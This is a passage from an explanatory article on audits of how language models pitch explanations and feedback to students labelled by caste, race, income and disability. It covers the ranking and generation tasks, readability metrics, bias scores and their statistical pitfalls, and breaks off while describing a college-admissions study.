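# How language models judge students' ability by caste, race and income

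## What does it mean for a language model to judge a student's ability?

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, produce text by predicting how a given text is likely to continue. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of 70 empirical studies, notes that students use them to clarify difficult concepts, solve problems and sometimes write whole assignments. School districts across the United States are piloting products that run on these models, such as Khanmigo and MagicSchool, according to *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026). To explain a subject to a student, a model has to choose a level, which determines how many steps it shows, which words it defines and where it begins. If it has seen none of the student's work, it has to base the level on something else, which could be the student's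 social group.

Suppose a model is asked twice to explain which positive integer n makes n/2 + 18/n smallest, a problem from MATH, a public collection of competition questions. The requests are identical except that one is for "a high-income student" and the other is for "a low-income student". The explanation for the high-income student takes two lines. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, the sum cannot fall below 6, and it equals 6 when n/2 = 18/n, so n = 6. The explanation for the low-income student tries n = 4, 5, 6 and 7, gets 6.5, 6.1, 6 and about 6.07, and picks the smallest. Both students get the right answer, but only the first sees the inequality, which can also be used on other problems.

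That pair is invented to show only a difference in income. Real outputs show the same kind of contrast in other subjects. In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to explain exchange rates. The version for a low-income student was about two friends trading apples for oranges, while the version for a high-income student mentioned international business and investments.

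An *ability estimate* is whatever a model's output states or implies about how much a student can understand or achieve. For a model to judge ability in this sense, it is enough that its output changes when the description of the student does, whether or not the model holds an opinion of the student.

### Where the estimate shows

Sometimes the estimate is explicit. Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, told six models to act as a school counsellor with 15 years of experience and to answer with a single letter. One question asked for the student's potential, from below average to exceptional. Another asked for a course placement, from remedial to honors, and a third for the student's future, from the service industry to a professional career. In the least detailed version, the models were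 told only that, for example, "a low-income student" was being considered for college recommendations.

More often, researchers infer a model's estimate of a student's ability from a choice it makes. Weissburg and colleagues gave models several ready-made explanations of one subject, in random order, and asked which suited the student. Some came from a video series by the magazine *WIRED* in which an expert explains one topic at five levels of difficulty. For origami, the lowest level describes folding a paper crane and the highest discusses solar panels that unfold in space. A model that picks the crane explanation for one student and the solar panel explanation for another has implicitly ranked the second student's ability higher.

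The wording of a model's feedback can also imply an estimate of the student's ability. Tan and colleagues took 600 essays by eighth-grade students and had four models comment on each essay several times, changing only a sentence about the writer, such as "The student is Black / African American." Feedback for students whom the prompt marked by race, language or disability often contained more praise and less substantive criticism. Although praise may look like a sign of a high estimate, it implies a low one when it replaces advice on how to improve the argument. Tan and colleagues cite research that found the same habit in human teachers.

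How a tutor helps a student also reflects its judgment of the student's ability. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) scored whether tutoring models gave the answer away too early, broke a problem into smaller questions, and offered a next step the student could act on. A tutor that gives one student the answer and another a hint has made different assumptions about what each could do alone, even if its sentences are equally difficult in both conversations.

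### The Indian and American labels

Much of the evidence comes from India and the United States, and the labels in the tests mean little without some background.

Caste is a hereditary social ranking. The Indian state uses official categories to reserve places in public colleges. The Scheduled Castes (SC) are groups that caste society treated as untouchable; many of their members call themselves Dalits. The Scheduled Tribes (ST) are indigenous communities. The Other Backward Classes (OBC) are a large and mixed set of groups that the state regards as socially and educationally disadvantaged, and General covers everyone else. *Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026), the main audit of models on Indian student profiles, uses these categories rather than social labels such as Brahmin or Dalit because the official categories determine access to institutions.

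The Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) are among India's most selective engineering colleges. They admit students through the Joint Entrance Examination (JEE), a national test in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Applicants for reserved places must also pass it, though with lower qualifying marks, so an "SC student at an IIT" has already passed a very hard exam.

A profile may also give the medium of instruction, the language in which a student's school taught. Indian states run schools in regional languages as a matter of policy and to maintain cultural continuity, and the National Education Policy of 2020 favours the mother tongue through Grade 5 and beyond. English-medium schooling is correlated with income, caste and family background. A reader can therefore infer something about a student's English from the phrase "Hindi-medium", and also a good deal about the student's social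 position.

Among the American labels, the Ivy League is a group of eight old, private and highly selective universities. Community colleges are public, cheap and mostly open to anyone with a high school diploma. Many capable students go there for the price, so attending one is weak evidence of low attainment. Historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs) were founded to educate Black Americans when other institutions excluded them. They admit students of every race, but the label "HBCU" in a profile is still a clue to the student's race, even though it ostensibly describes a type of college.

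Gupta and colleagues combine such labels into student profiles, such as "General from IIT from Metro area English-medium educated CBSE board Male low-income", where CBSE is a national school board. They print two explanations that the open model Qwen 2.5-32B wrote for the same physics question, about the phase angle in a circuit with a lamp and a capacitor. The first is for an able-bodied, high-income, General-category student from a big city and an IIT. It opens with the student's prestigious college and English-medium schooling, includes the line "we can assume a solid understanding of basic physics concepts", and then begins the calculation. The second is for a disabled, low-income ST student from a rural area and a state college. It includes a promise of simple language and everyday comparisons, followed by an explanation of what a capacitor is. On readability formulas, which express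 a text's difficulty as an American school grade, the first scores 18.66 and the second 8.42.

That huge gap can't be attributed to any one label, because the profiles differ in caste category, income, disability, location, college and school board. The harder text also isn't obviously better. It calculates the voltage across the capacitor by subtracting 100 from 200, but the correct figure is about 173 volts because the two voltages in an alternating current circuit peak at different moments, though the final angle it gives is correct.

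### Three things a model may be estimating

What exactly did Qwen assume about the rural student? There are at least three possibilities, and the literature often runs them together.

*Prior attainment* is what a student has learned so far. *Command of the teaching language* is how easily the student follows an explanation in, for instance, English. *Capacity to learn* is what the student could come to understand with decent teaching. Students are often strong in one of these and weak in another. A student who has just left a Hindi-medium school may know more calculus than any of their classmates but read English slowly. Another student may not know calculus because their school never offered it, which doesn't show whether they could learn it.

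Each estimate calls for a different response. A student who reads English slowly should get shorter sentences but the same mathematics. A student with gaps in prior attainment should start with earlier material and work toward the same goal. Only a low estimate of capacity would be a reason to lower the goal, and a label such as "low-income" is very poor evidence of low capacity.

The test prompts blur the distinction between capacity and attainment. Weissburg and colleagues told models to choose an explanation "based on your estimation of their abilities and experience with the topic", which covers both. Gupta and colleagues asked for an explanation suited to the student's "experience and prior knowledge", which concerns attainment, but then treated a low difficulty level as a sign that the model had inferred low capability. That inference is hasty, because a model that has to guess prior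 knowledge from a student's group alone may be reproducing the fact that poorer students have on average had worse schooling. Such a guess can be unfair to the individual, and wrong, without being a claim about what the student is able to learn.

Language muddies things further, because readability formulas work from the length of words and sentences. A lower score for Hindi-medium students could reflect plainer English around the same mathematics. Gupta and colleagues grant that simpler English may help students with limited proficiency. Their objection is that the model infers proficiency "from identity rather than evidence", and it is a fair one, since a student from a Hindi-medium school may have excellent English. In the physics example, language is an unlikely explanation: the printed profiles list both students as English-medium, and the second explanation mentions the student's English-medium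 education. (The caption calls that student Hindi-medium, apparently by mistake.)

Asking a model about a student's "potential", as Adamczyk and colleagues did, comes closest to asking about capacity. Their question about the likelihood of success is less direct, because a capable student may drop out of college for lack of money. Zhao and colleagues varied first language and family income separately, so they could distinguish the effects of each. Across their five tutors, cues about language and immigration produced larger gaps in tutoring behaviour than cues about income did. An audit that mixed the two might easily have attributed a language effect to poverty.

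### Stereotype effects and reverse bias

When a student's group membership changes a model's estimate of their ability, the change is a *stereotype effect* if it agrees with a common social stereotype and *reverse bias* if it runs against the stereotype. Both terms describe how the model's outputs differ, not whether an estimate was correct for a particular student.

Some stereotypes are flattering, so a stereotype effect can raise an estimate. In the college counselling experiment, Adamczyk and colleagues found that when the label was the only information, models rated Asian girls 0.36 points above an unlabelled "student" on a scale from 1 to 4, and African American girls 0.37 points above. The first shift is a stereotype effect because it matches the "model minority" image of Asian Americans, while the second is reverse bias because the common stereotype underrates Black students. The shifts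 are almost the same size, so classifying them requires knowing the society's stereotypes. In the same setting, models rated low-income students 0.42 points below the unlabelled student, which is the more familiar kind of stereotype effect.

One model can show both stereotype effects and reverse bias. In one of the tests by Weissburg and colleagues, GPT-4o chose between short news articles at three levels. It chose easier texts for "female" than for "male" students, which fits the stereotype, but harder texts for physically disabled students than for able-bodied ones, which goes against it. Both differences reversed when GPT-4o wrote its own explanations. Papers also use the terms differently. Gupta and colleagues call it "reverse bias" when disabled students mostly get simpler explanations, which is a stereotype effect by the definition used here.

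Weissburg and colleagues count bias in both directions as harmful, even though reverse bias can look harmless or like a welcome correction. They argue that students learn best at a suitable level of difficulty. An explanation pitched too low leaves out material the student could have used, and one pitched too high skips groundwork the student needed. The two errors may not be equally serious, though, because a student can ask a tutor to slow down but can't easily ask for material they have never heard of.

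### How the model comes to know a student's group

A model can judge a student by group only if it has some information about the group. Most simply, someone supplies it. A student may mention growing up poor, or a teacher may paste a description into the request. Software can also supply it automatically. Tan and colleagues note that education companies now have databases that link test scores, attendance and disciplinary records to race, gender and socioeconomic status. Nearly all the audits state the group directly because this gives the cleanest comparison.

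Memory is a second route, because some chatbots store facts from earlier conversations and use them in later ones. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory, explains that the system saves a fact when the user asks it to or when it picks out something that may be useful later. OpenAI's policy bars storing sensitive data, such as race, religion or health, unless the user requests it, but its examples don't include income or schooling.

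It is unclear whether a remembered line about a user changes much. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) found that adding user profiles to memory significantly altered the performance of 11 out of 15 models, but the task was understanding emotions, which is quite different from teaching algebra. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested whether models left important information out of their answers. It predicted that one stored line about the user, such as low income or English as a second language, would raise the rate of omission by at least 10 percentage points in two of the models, but the largest increase for any model was 8 points, for English as a second language. For low income, no increase exceeded 5 points or was distinguishable from zero. Omission is a different outcome from difficulty, so these results don't rule out an effect on teaching, but they count against assuming that any stored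 trait will have a large one.

Finally, the model can infer the group from indirect cues. Weissburg and colleagues note that cues such as names, school zip codes, language and past written work can reveal a student's group. Many Indian surnames also indicate caste. When Tan and colleagues replaced the explicit descriptions with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, some of the same shifts in feedback appeared, but they were smaller and less consistent.

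This affects how well the audits' results apply to ordinary use. Gupta and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the true extent of bias, because real products might give a model more personal information to react to. But the experiment with names suggests that these results overstate the bias for a student who simply types in a question, since a model given only a name will probably react less than one given "ST", "rural" and "low-income" in a single line.

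## How is the ability that a model assumes measured?

Researchers use *paired-profile tests* to measure how able a model assumes a student is. They change only the student's group between requests, so a consistent difference between the outputs must come from the group label. Economists use the same design when they send employers identical CVs under different names.

### Choosing the profiles

Weissburg and colleagues wrote 27 labels in six categories: race and ethnicity, sex and gender, disability, religion, national origin, and income. They put each label into the phrase "a(n) ... student" and gave the models the same topics for every label. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero so that random variation would not be mistaken for an effect of the label. They also added three labels with an obvious order of ability: "beginner", "average"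 and "expert". If a score tracks assumed ability, it should be highest for "expert".

Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) borrowed this method in *Language, Caste, and Context*, an earlier version of *Compounding Disadvantage*, but gave each student a set of labels. The seven kinds of label in the Indian profiles allow 2,592 combinations, and the team sampled 100 of them. *Compounding Disadvantage* added disability to the labels.

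Combined profiles can show how labels act together, but they make it harder to isolate the effect of any one label. Gupta and colleagues estimate the effect of caste by comparing the average for all General profiles with the average for all SC profiles. The later version's Indian sample has 29 General, 26 SC and 20 ST profiles. With numbers this small, the SC profiles may happen to include more rural or low-income students than the General ones, and part of an apparent caste gap could come from income. A stricter design would use every profile twice and change only the caste.

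### The ranking task and Mean Choice Value

In the *ranking task*, the model picks one of several ready-made texts for the student. Weissburg and colleagues first tell the model, in a standing instruction, that it is a helpful teacher who personalises learning and that the texts differ in complexity and required knowledge. A second message names the student and ends with "Do not provide reasoning, only the letter of the choice."

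Gupta and colleagues used a shorter prompt, similar to the simplified one that Weissburg and colleagues printed in the body of their paper. It tells the model that it is "an expert educational assistant" teaching a student with a given profile about a topic such as algebra, and the model answers with a number from 1 to 5. Both prompts ask the model to adapt to the student, so some response to the profile is expected. Both teams also tried a version in which the model plays the student and chooses for itself, and they found much the same patterns.

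The *Mean Choice Value* (MCV) is the average level that the model picks for a profile:

MCV(model, profile) = average, over all topics, of the level chosen

Suppose a model picks levels 2, 3, 3 and 4 on four topics for a high-income student, and levels 1, 3, 2 and 4 on the same topics for a low-income student. The MCVs are 3.0 and 2.5, a gap of half a level.

The significance of half a level depends on the texts. News In Levels, one of the collections that Weissburg and colleagues used, retells each news story at three levels for learners of English. The easiest version of a story about a meteor shower begins "Every April, dust from a comet comes near earth", while the hardest describes particles entering the atmosphere "on parallel courses". Choosing an easy version mostly implies a low estimate of the student's English. In the *WIRED* collection, the content changes as well as the language,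 as with the origami crane and the solar panels.

In the mathematics collection, drawn from the MATH competition problems, the five options are different problems, each with its solution. A model that picks Level 1 therefore gives the student an easier problem, which comes much closer to lowering the goal than explaining the same material more simply would.

The number of choices behind an MCV varies a lot. News In Levels supplied 3,555 stories. *WIRED* supplied only 26 subjects, so the team ran each one in ten random orders, which also helps to even out any habit of picking, for instance, the first option. Gupta and colleagues collected one choice per profile for each of seven branches of mathematics, so changing a single choice from Level 1 to Level 5 moves a profile's MCV by 0.57. An extreme score for an individual profile therefore means very little, but the average over the 26 SC profiles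 is steadier because it rests on 182 choices.

### The generation task and Mean Grade Level

In the *generation task*, the model writes its own explanation. Weissburg and colleagues asked for the most suitable explanation of each of 207 topics, such as border security and plumbing. Gupta and colleagues asked for a solution to a specific problem that suited the student's "background and learning level". They used 21 mid-level problems from MATH and 50 from JEEBench, a collection of questions from the IIT entrance examination. With 100 profiles per country, each model wrote 2,100 explanations for the MATH problems and 5,000 for the JEEBench problems.

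Scoring thousands of explanations by hand would be expensive, so both teams used readability formulas. The best known is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which dates from 1975 and came out of work on reading material for the US Navy:

Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A result of 8 stands for text that an eighth-grader can read. Meaning plays no part in the calculation. Here are two short passages that teach the same rule:

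> In a right triangle, square the two shorter sides. Add the two answers together. Then take the square root to find the longest side.

> In a right triangle, the length of the hypotenuse equals the square root of the sum of the squares of the two remaining sides.

Both passages have 24 words. The first has three sentences and 31 syllables, so its grade is 0.39 × 8 + 11.8 × 1.292 − 15.59, or about 2.8. The second has one sentence and 32 syllables, so its grade is 0.39 × 24 + 11.8 × 1.333 − 15.59, or about 9.5. The difference in sentence length accounts for 6.2 of the 6.7 grades between them.

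Both teams average Flesch-Kincaid with two other formulas. The Gunning Fog index combines sentence length with the share of words that have three or more syllables. The Coleman-Liau index counts letters instead of syllables. For the two passages, the results are:

| Formula | Three sentences | One sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid | 2.8 | 9.5 |
| Gunning Fog | 6.5 | 14.6 |
| Coleman-Liau | 6.2 | 7.7 |
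| Average | 5.2 | 10.6 |

The *Mean Grade Level* (MGL) is this average taken over all the explanations for a profile. Weissburg and colleagues justify combining the formulas by their close agreement, with correlations above 0.96 on the study's data. This agreement shows that the formulas respond to the same features of a text, but not that those features make an explanation hard.

The second passage is arguably harder for a beginner because it uses the word "hypotenuse" and packs the procedure into one sentence. But both passages teach the same theorem, so a gap of five grades can come entirely from wording.

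The evidence that MGL tracks the level a model writes for is better for general topics. When Weissburg and colleagues named the five audiences of the *WIRED* videos, the explanations scored about 7 for a child, 10 for a teenager, 13 for a college student, 17 for a graduate student and 20 for an expert. The scores rise in the right order and by large steps. Their absolute values need some caution, since a seventh-grade text is too hard for many children.

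### Readability formulas and equations

Mathematics is a much worse fit, because an argument that most adults couldn't follow can be written in words a twelve-year-old knows. For example, one of the hardest problems in the MATH collection defines g(x) = x⁵ + x⁴ + x³ + x² + x + 1 and asks for the remainder when g(x¹²) is divided by g(x). The solution can be very short. Since (x − 1)g(x) = x⁶ − 1, each of the six terms of g(x¹²) leaves a remainder of 1, so the answer is 6.

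Equations also make the counts of words, syllables and sentences unreliable. Someone has to decide whether an equals sign is a word, how many syllables x² has, and whether the point in 0.5 ends a sentence. A derivation several lines long may contain no full stop. If the software adds 30 symbols from the derivation to the preceding sentence, the first term of the Flesch-Kincaid formula rises by 0.39 × 30, or 11.7 grades. Short symbols also reduce the average word length, which lowers the score, so the net error is hard to predict.

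The scores suggest that something like this happened. In the audit by Gupta and colleagues, the open model GPT-OSS 20B explained an engineering entrance problem in text that scored 0.99, the level of a first-grader. Qwen 2.5-32B explained a mid-level competition problem in text that scored 30.91. Neither figure makes sense as a school grade, and the second is above the 0 to 25 range that Weissburg and colleagues gave for the measure.

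These errors can bias comparisons between groups rather than just add noise, because a student's profile may change the layout of an answer. If a model writes numbered steps for one student and a continuous derivation for another, the formulas can give scores several grades apart even though the mathematics is identical. Weissburg and colleagues recognised that in mathematics the difficulty of the language may not match the difficulty of the content. They tested mathematics only with the ranking task and kept their generation task to general topics. Gupta and colleagues applied MGL to mathematics, physics and chemistry, where it is least reliable.

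### The lamp and the capacitor

Qwen's two explanations of the lamp-and-capacitor problem, which scored 18.66 and 8.42, show how far grade level and quality can diverge. Both make the mistake of subtracting the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200. The lamp's and the capacitor's voltages peak a quarter of a cycle apart, so they combine like the short sides of a right triangle, with the supply voltage as the longest side:

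capacitor voltage = √(200² − 100²) = √30,000 ≈ 173 volts

The problem is to find the phase angle, which measures how far the current and the supply voltage are out of step. Its cosine is the lamp's voltage divided by the supply's, 100 ÷ 200, so the angle is 60 degrees. The explanation with the higher score gives this answer, but its working treats the voltages across the lamp and the capacitor as equal, which would make the angle 45 degrees. By grade level, the privileged student's explanation was about ten years more advanced than the other one, but both contained the same physics mistake.

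Another problem is that Gupta and colleagues limited answers to 512 tokens (word fragments), or somewhat under 400 English words. An explanation that begins with what a capacitor is may be cut off before it reaches the calculation. The formulas then score mostly the plain introduction, whereas in an answer with no introduction they score the technical part. Some of the gap in MGL could therefore come from where the text stopped. Comparing only finished answers, or only the passages that solve the problem, would show how much.

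### What the ranking task adds, and where it fails

MCV avoids most of these problems. The people who compiled the collection set the levels, so punctuation and cut-off answers can't change them. On the mathematics problems, MCV also detects whether a model chooses harder or easier content, which MGL can miss completely. If a model wrote equally plain sentences for every student but gave some of them easier problems, only MCV would show a gap.

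The ranking task also has a serious weakness, which showed up in the results for the "expert" label. In many of the models Weissburg and colleagues tested, "expert" and "high-income" students received lower levels than expected. When the team asked GPT-4o about these choices, its justification was that advanced students are best suited to "high-level" explanations. The phrase can mean either an advanced text or a broad overview, and the model may have been choosing overviews.

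Weissburg and colleagues treat the two labels as special cases because GPT-4o described no other low-scoring group as advanced. That is reasonable, but it relies on the model's explanation of its own choice, which may not reflect how it made that choice. If a low level can sometimes go with a high estimate of ability, an MCV gap needs support from another measure before anyone reads it as a judgment of ability. In the generation task, the beginner, average and expert labels were in the right order.

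Refusals can also distort MCV. Llama 3.1 405B refused to choose more than 90 percent of the time for "black" and "native american" students, and less than 20 percent of the time for every other group. Weissburg and colleagues removed the refusals, so this model's averages for those two groups come from the fewer than 10 percent of responses that remained, which may be unusual.

### The two bias scores

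MCV runs from 1 to 5 and MGL runs over school grades, so the two are hard to compare directly. Weissburg and colleagues put them on a common scale with a *normalised score*. For each label in a category, such as income or religion, they subtract the category's average and divide by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely values spread around their average:

Z(label) = (label's score − average score in the category) ÷ standard deviation in the category

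Here the label's score is its MCV or MGL. *Mean Absolute Bias* (MAB) is the average size of Z in the category, ignoring its sign. *Maximum Difference Bias* (MDB) is the highest Z minus the lowest. Weissburg and colleagues write that lower is better for both.

The trouble is in the division. Take a category with two labels whose MGLs are 10.1 and 10.0. The average is 10.05, each label lies 0.05 from it, and the standard deviation is also 0.05. The normalised scores are +1 and −1. Now let the MGLs be 12 and 8, a gap of four school years. The average is 10, the standard deviation is 2, and the scores are again +1 and −1. In both cases MAB is 1 and MDB is 2. (Some software uses a slightly different standard deviation, which turns these into 0.71 and 1.41, but still the same in both cases.)

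More labels don't solve the problem. With three labels, MAB always falls between 0.82 and 0.94 and MDB between 2.12 and 2.45, whatever the size of the gaps, because the scores reflect only how the labels are spaced relative to one another. MAB can never exceed 1. The maximum MDB is the square root of twice the number of labels, which is 2 for two labels and about 3.5 for six, so a category can score higher just because it has more labels.

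All this assumes that the standard deviation is the spread of the label averages, as in the printed equation. The text describes the symbol only as "the standard deviation" and refers readers to plots in the appendix for each category's values. If the calculation used the spread of individual choices or explanations instead, the equation would be wrong and the scores would reflect the size of the gap. The advice that scores closer to zero are better makes sense only in that case, because under the printed equation the scores in a category can't all be close to zero unless the labels tie exactly.

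On either reading, the normalised scores still show how the labels rank. Weissburg and colleagues also give confidence intervals from bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the results and recalculating the score. If two groups differed only by luck, their order would keep changing from sample to sample and the intervals would be wide. They tested significance with the Friedman test, which ranks the labels within each topic and checks whether some consistently rank higher. This test suits the data because the model is given the same topics under every label. But it ignores the size of the differences, so with thousands of news stories even a tiny difference can easily be statistically significant.

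Gupta and colleagues kept the names of the two scores but reported different quantities. The earlier version of their paper defines both on normalised scores, then gives MABs of up to 1.70 and MDBs of up to 15.8 "grade levels". An MAB above 1 is impossible if the normalising and the averaging cover the same set of scores, and normalised scores are not measured in grade levels. In the ranking task, MDB reached 4.0 for every model, which is the difference between the top level, 5, and the bottom level, 1. A model gets this score if it picks each of those levels at least once among hundreds of choices.

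The later version's tables use the two names for another figure, the distance in ordinary units between the overall average and the group furthest from it. For GPT-4o-mini on the entrance problems with American profiles, the explanations averaged 11.33 for able-bodied students and 10.57 for disabled students. The table lists a bias of 0.38 for disability, which is half the gap. This figure is a number of school grades, so it is easier to interpret than a normalised score, but it isn't comparable with the MAB in Weissburg and colleagues. For either paper, the group averages are the safest figures to use.

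### Cohen's d and the problem of many comparisons

*Cohen's d* puts a gap on a common scale without losing its size. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual results. For GPT-4o-mini on the entrance problems with Indian profiles, Gupta and colleagues report an average of 11.11 for high-income students and 10.68 for low-income students. Individual explanations have a standard deviation of about 2.01, so

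d = (11.11 − 10.68) ÷ 2.01 ≈ 0.21

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A d of 0.21 means that if someone drew one explanation at random from each group, the high-income one would have the higher score about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if income made no difference. With the same standard deviation, the gaps of 0.1 and 4 grades that looked identical in the normalised scores would have d values of 0.05 and 1.99.

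A model can shift its answers consistently and still have a small d, because the standard deviation includes differences between problems, some of which need longer words than others. For example, a model could simplify every answer for low-income students by 0.43 grades, and d would still be 0.21. Comparing the two groups problem by problem would detect that kind of steady shift.

Researchers usually check whether a gap could be due to chance with a *p-value*, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the label had no effect. A common threshold is 0.05. The later version of the audit makes 928 comparisons across models, tasks and groups, so about 46 of them would fall below 0.05 by chance even if no label had any effect.

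*False discovery rate* (FDR) correction deals with this by tightening the threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which Gupta and colleagues use, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own limit: 0.05 times its position in the list, divided by the number of comparisons. Suppose there are five comparisons with p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The first three pass. The fourth would have counted as significant on its own, but 0.045 is above its limit of 0.04, so it drops out. (Strictly, the method finds the last p-value in the list that meets its limit and accepts everything before it.)

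In the audit, 209 of the 928 comparisons remain statistically significant after correction. The correction is meant to keep the expected share of false positives among them to 5 percent, or about ten.

That promise holds only if the individual p-values are sound, and there is reason to doubt them. The income gap above has a p-value of about 7 in 100 billion, which is very low for such a small effect, because the test treats 1,900 high-income and 1,850 low-income explanations as independent evidence. But these explanations come from only 38 high-income and 37 low-income profiles, each with the same 50 problems. If the high-income profiles happen to include more students from big cities, that imbalance recurs in all 50 explanations for each of those profiles, and adding more problems would lower the p-value without making the comparison fairer. A test on the 75 profile averages would account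 for this, and some of the 209 results, especially those near the threshold, might no longer be significant.

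## Do models expect less of students from poor families?

They mostly do, if a model is told only a student's family income and writes the explanation itself. The results are less consistent when a model picks from ready-made texts, and the effect reverses when a model decides which applicants a college should admit.

Much of the evidence on teaching comes from *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, which Weissburg and colleagues posted online in October 2024 and published in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference in April 2025. It was the first large audit of its kind, and most later studies use its methods or cite its results.

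### Income in the first large audit

The audit covers nine models, but they didn't all do the same tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did most of the tasks. GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo only chose between ready-made texts. Mistral Large 2 and o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, only wrote explanations, and only on the 26 *WIRED* subjects. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did some choosing and some writing.

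There are more than 17,000 ready-made texts, covering over 4,000 subjects. About 60 percent are the news stories for learners of English. GPT-4o itself wrote another large set, which explains each of 524 subjects at five levels. The rest come from the *WIRED* videos and the competition mathematics problems.

Income had the highest Mean Absolute Bias of the six label categories in all three main models. Income and disability had the highest Maximum Difference Bias. Sex and race had the lowest values on both measures. Weissburg and colleagues found no model that was clearly the most biased. The differences between labels were statistically significant in every category, with occasional exceptions for national origin.

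The comparison between categories depends on the normalised scores, which may not reflect the size of the gaps at all, so the claim that income matters more than race needs other support. Gupta and colleagues provide some: they compared group averages directly and found more significant gaps for income than for any other attribute. All four of their models produced more complex explanations for high-income students.

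According to a footnote in the audit, the pattern for the income labels closely matched the pattern for "beginner", "average" and "expert" in nearly all the experiments. The models treated a family's income much like a statement about how far the student had got in the subject. This comparison may be more informative than the headline scores, and it is safer because it concerns only the order of the labels.

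### When poor students got the harder text

When the models wrote their own explanations, the three main ones all showed strong stereotype effects for income, using simpler language for low-income students than for high-income ones. The results for race and sex in the same task were mixed and sometimes ran against the stereotype.

In the ranking task, however, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B showed reverse bias in every category, including income. GPT-4o showed neither pattern consistently.

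Gemini and Llama's apparent bias in favor of poor students may come from the usual association between money and expertise. Many models picked easy texts for "expert" and "high-income" students. If a model gives experts a "high-level" overview instead of an advanced text, and also treats rich students like experts, it will give rich students the overview too, and so appear to rank poor students higher.

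This reading fits the income results well, but it doesn't obviously explain why the same two models reversed the pattern for race or disability. The evidence for the overviews also comes only from GPT-4o's explanation of its own choices, and Weissburg and colleagues report no such explanation from Gemini or Llama. Alternatively, the companies may have trained these models to avoid stereotypes, and the training may have overcorrected when the choice was explicit. The audit's results don't show which explanation is right. For income, the generation results are the better guide, because in that task the models also put "beginner", "average" and "expert" in the right order.

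Weissburg and colleagues tried several variations to see whether the patterns depended on details of the set-up:

- Replacing "student" with "person", "human" or "individual" made no significant difference.
- Sorting the news stories by topic, first by hand into seven groups and then with software into as many as 70, revealed no topic where the models behaved differently.
- Having the model play the student gave similar results in GPT-4o for every category, but in other models the income pattern varied somewhat between the two roles.
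- With the mathematics problems, the patterns were again similar.

The mathematics result is the most useful of these as evidence about income, because a guess that poor students read English less well can't easily explain why the model picks different competition problems for them.

Sometimes a model objected that it would be wrong to choose an explanation based on the student's characteristics, then chose one anyway. Weissburg and colleagues found that these partial refusals did not significantly affect the overall results.

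### Repeats on newer models

All nine models are versions from 2024, and newer ones have replaced them. The closest thing to a repeat is by Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, a set of fairness tests covering nine uses of language models, from medicine to news summaries. For education they took over the ranking task and ran it on eight models, including several from 2025. They combined the two bias scores into one fairness score from 0 to 1, where higher is fairer:

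| Model | Fairness in education |
|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.67 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.43 |
| Llama 8B | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.41 |
| o4-mini | 0.25 |
| Llama 1B | 0.20 |

So the problem persisted in the next generation. Mekky and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models do worse in education. They base this on o4-mini, the only reasoning model of the eight, which scored half the average of the other three closed models. I would not put much weight on a single model, especially since GPT-4.1 and its smaller version differ by 0.26, more than the 0.16 between GPT-4.1 and o4-mini.

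The score also pools all the categories, so it can't show whether the gap between rich and poor students has grown or shrunk. The doubts about the normalised scores also apply to it. The small Llama 3B may score high only because the description of the student has little effect on its answers.

The tutoring tests by Zhao and colleagues isolate income and include a more recent model, GPT-5-mini. The tutor's instructions described, for instance, "a Grade 9 student from a low-income family". In other runs, the family was middle-class or high-income. A second model played the student. Its instructions never mentioned income and always described the same struggling, unmotivated learner who makes mistakes and asks for the answer. The two worked on a problem for up to ten turns.

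Zhao and colleagues found smaller and more scattered gaps in tutoring by income than by first language or immigration. They compared the conversations question by question, ranking the questions by how much the tutoring differed between two groups and then comparing the total ranks on each side. The resulting measure, *r*, runs from −1 to 1. An *r* of 0.10, their threshold for a gap that matters in practice, means the total ranks split 55 to 45. The largest gap by first language or immigration reached 0.28.

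Two features of the analysis limit what we can conclude about income. The published comparison averages the absolute value of r, so it doesn't show whether a gap favours richer or poorer students. This average is also positive even when there is no effect. GPT-5-mini worked on only 150 questions each in physics and chemistry, and with that many pairs, chance alone would give an average of about 0.075, not far below the threshold.

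Still, the smaller gaps are plausible, because these tutors could read the student's answers during the conversation, while the models in the earlier audit had only the label.

### Poor applicants and college admissions

In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) found that poor applicants did well when language models decided on college admissions. This suggests that the models aren't simply biased against poor people.

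The researchers created 30,000 fictional applicants to American colleges. Each profile listed school grades, a score on the SAT (a standard admissions test), the number of extracurricular activities, and any leadership roles and awards. It also gave four clues to the family's circumstances: the ZIP code, whether the high school was public or private, whether the applicant qualified for an application fee waiver, and whether they would be the first in their family to attend college. The researchers matched the profiles to published statistics, so richer applicants tended to have higher test scores, as they do in reality.

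Four small open models, from the Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and Llama families, played members of the admissions committees at 60 real colleges, 20 at each of three levels of selectivity. In the quick version, the model answered only "admit" or "reject", which produced 4.8 million decisions. In the reasoned version, with about 240,000 prompts, the model first gave its reasoning in up to five sentences.

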